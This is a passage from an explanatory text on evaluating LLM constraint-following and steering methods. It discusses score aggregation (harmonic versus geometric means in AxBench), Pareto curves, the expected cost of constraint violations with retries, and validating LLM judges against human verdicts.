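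The weights need a justification, because a high score on one part can make up for a complete failure on the other. In the example, system A scores higher than system B if adherence gets more than two-thirds of the weight. If adherence gets 10% of the weight, a reply that breaks the constraint could still score 90%, even if the receiving program can't read it.

#### Harmonic and geometric means

Harmonic and geometric means limit this kind of compensation, because both fall to zero if any part is zero. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, use a harmonic mean to compare ways of adding a concept to a model's replies. An LLM judge gives each reply 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept (c), for how well the reply relates to the instruction (i) and for fluency (f). The overall score is:

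3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

The AxBench paper defines its score as a harmonic mean, so a reply with scores of 2, 2 and 1 gets 1.5. Macocco and colleagues instead describe the AxBench score as a geometric mean, which would be 1.59 for the same reply.

The result also depends on whether researchers take the harmonic mean of each reply's scores or of a system's average scores. Suppose half the replies score 2 for the concept and 0 for the instruction, and the other half score the reverse. Every reply then has a harmonic mean of 0, but the system's averages are both 1, so their harmonic mean is 1. Scoring each reply first is safer, because averaging first can give a system a nonzero score even when none of its replies does both things.

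In AxBench, prompting averaged 0.89 out of 2, the best steering method 0.54 and sparse autoencoders 0.17. A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that separates a model's activations into features, which researchers can strengthen to steer the text. Wu and colleagues tried 14 strengths for each steering method, chose the best on half the instructions and scored it on the other half, so that a strength that did well by chance would not inflate the result.

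Even so, the ranking depended on how well each method was set up. When Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, selected and labelled the features more carefully, sparse autoencoders came close to the benchmark's reference score for LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that needs relatively little compute. LoRA had scored 0.62 in the original comparison.

#### Comparing the whole range of settings

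A single score can also hide the effect of a method's strength setting. A Pareto curve shows adherence and quality at every setting worth considering. A setting belongs on the curve if no other setting does better on one measure without doing worse on the other.

In the LLaDA experiment with ten required keywords, guidance weights of 0.5, 1 and 2 are all on the trade-off curve, because each gain in success came with worse perplexity. A weight of 4 is not on the curve, because it had lower success and worse perplexity than a weight of 0.5.

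Wu and colleagues plotted such curves for the steering methods in AxBench. Stronger steering always made replies less relevant to the instruction, and when applied to the models' earlier layers, it eventually reduced the concept's presence in the replies too. Their own method, ReFT-r1, had the highest concept score at every level of relevance. This is stronger evidence than a higher score at one setting. However, a curve is only as reliable as the scores it plots, and a developer still has to decide which point on it to use.

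To reduce the curves to a single comparison of adherence, researchers adjust each method until the quality scores match, then measure how often each meets the constraint. This suits a developer who knows the lowest acceptable quality. But if the curves cross, which method does better depends on the quality level chosen, and a plain prompt can't be adjusted this way because it has no strength setting.

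### What a violation costs

System B wins under every formula in the table, but none of them takes account of what happens after a violation. If a violation is simply worth nothing, B averages 0.8 × 8 = 6.4 points and A averages 4. If each violation also causes a loss of L points, B's average becomes:

0.8 × 8 − 0.2 × L = 6.4 − 0.2L

This falls below 4 when L is greater than 12, so A is the better choice when the penalty for a violation is more than 12 points, which is the value of one and a half of B's good answers. The penalty is probably much lower for a chatbot asked to keep a reply under 100 words, but it could be far higher for a program that writes a wrongly formatted dose into a medical record.

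If a program can detect the violation, it can ask B to try again. With up to two retries and independent failures, the chance that B eventually complies is:

1 − 0.2³ = 0.992

The average number of calls is 1 + 0.2 + 0.04 = 1.24. B's average rises to 7.9 points, and the program can discard the remaining 0.8% of replies or send those requests to system A. When the program can detect failures, there is little reason to accept A's weaker answers unless the extra calls are too slow or expensive.

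Assuming that retries are independent favors B, because some prompts are much harder than others. If B always fails on the same 20% of prompts, retrying never helps, and the average rises to 1.4 calls. A developer can check whether failures are independent by running the same prompts several times.

Detection may also be unreliable, especially when a soft constraint needs a judge. Suppose the judge catches only half of B's violations and never rejects a compliant reply. With up to two retries, B delivers a compliant reply 88.8% of the time and an undetected violation 11.1% of the time. A is then the better choice only if the penalty for a violation is more than about 28 points. The right weight for adherence therefore depends on how harmful a violation is and how likely it is to be caught, so a benchmark can't set one weight for every use.

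### Checks for a fair comparison

Comparisons of methods should use the same base model and, where possible, the same prompt. Otherwise, a difference between models can look like a difference between methods. Lorandi and Belz conclude that specialised systems consistently beat prompted general-purpose models, but several of the specialised systems used versions of GPT-2, while the prompted models were Falcon 40B and Llama 2 70B. Their result applies to those combinations of method and model, and newer chat models might do better. The methods should also be tuned to a similar extent, as the dispute over sparse autoencoders shows.

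Researchers should state in advance how they will treat replies that a program can't parse. They can score these replies as zero, search them for the answer, or leave them out. Leaving them out can be very misleading. If 60 of 100 replies parse and 54 of those are correct, accuracy is 90% among the parsed replies but 54% overall. In the experiments on output formats, searching badly formatted replies for the answer could turn an apparent gain from masking into a loss. Reporting both a strict and a lenient score avoids this confusion.

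#### Scoring quality with and without the constraint

A low quality score under a constraint may mean only that the model was bad at the task, not that the constraint hurt its performance. In *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving*, Qi, Peng and colleagues (2026) separate these explanations by starting with problems that a model has solved without constraints. They derive five constraints from its correct answer, covering length, keywords, method, style and structure, and add them to the prompt. Their metric, SustainScore, measures how often the model still solves the problem. The original correct answer already meets these constraints, so they can't make the problem impossible. A manual check found that 195 of 200 sampled constraints matched the original answer.

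With constraints added, Claude Sonnet 4.5 still solved 91.4% of the programming problems it had solved without them, the best result among 21 models. GPT-4.1 mini still solved only 50.8% of its problems, even though it met 90.9% of the constraints in IFEval, so its high adherence score did not mean it could keep its answers correct under constraints.

Some of the loss, however, has nothing to do with constraints. Problems chosen because the model solved them once include some lucky successes, which the model may not repeat. Qi and colleagues also gave the models longer prompts with the same meaning and no constraints. On mathematics, Qwen2.5 7B solved 92.7% of its problems again with the longer prompt and 86.5% with constraints, so more than half of its 13.5-point loss appeared without any constraint. For GLM-Z1 32B, the figures were 97.9% and 89.9%, so most of its loss did come from adding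 constraints. A fair test of this kind should use the unconstrained repeat as its baseline.

#### Using several metrics and testing the judge

Using several metrics protects against the faults of any one of them. The sentiment classifiers disagreed about GeDi, and a repetition measure revealed a weakness in CTRL that its SLOR score had hidden. But Lorandi and Belz also warn that too many metrics can obscure the result. A researcher who picks metrics from a long list after seeing the scores could support almost any conclusion, so it is better to choose a few beforehand, each to detect a particular kind of failure.

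Researchers who use an LLM judge as a metric should test it against human judgments. *IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu et al., 2026) collected human verdicts on 6,011 replies to 842 instructions and tested 22 judge models. It ranked one reply above another only if it met every constraint the other met and at least one more, which avoids weighing constraints against each other. The best judge, Gemini 3 Pro, had a rank correlation of 0.609 with the reference ranking, compared with 0.755 for people.

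The judges struggled mainly with spotting violations. Wen and colleagues scored them with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed cases and false alarms. Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.91 at recognising constraints that a reply had met and 0.68 at recognising violations. Qwen3 32B scored 0.85 and 0.34. About 75% of the constraints had been met, so a judge that approved everything would also score about 0.85 at recognising met constraints. A single agreement figure can therefore make a nearly useless judge look good, so researchers should report how many violations it catches.

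People also had trouble spotting violations, with an F1 score of 0.74. The judges did worse on subjective constraints, on instructions with many constraints and on better replies. A judge that works well on an older model's output may therefore need retesting before it scores a stronger model's.
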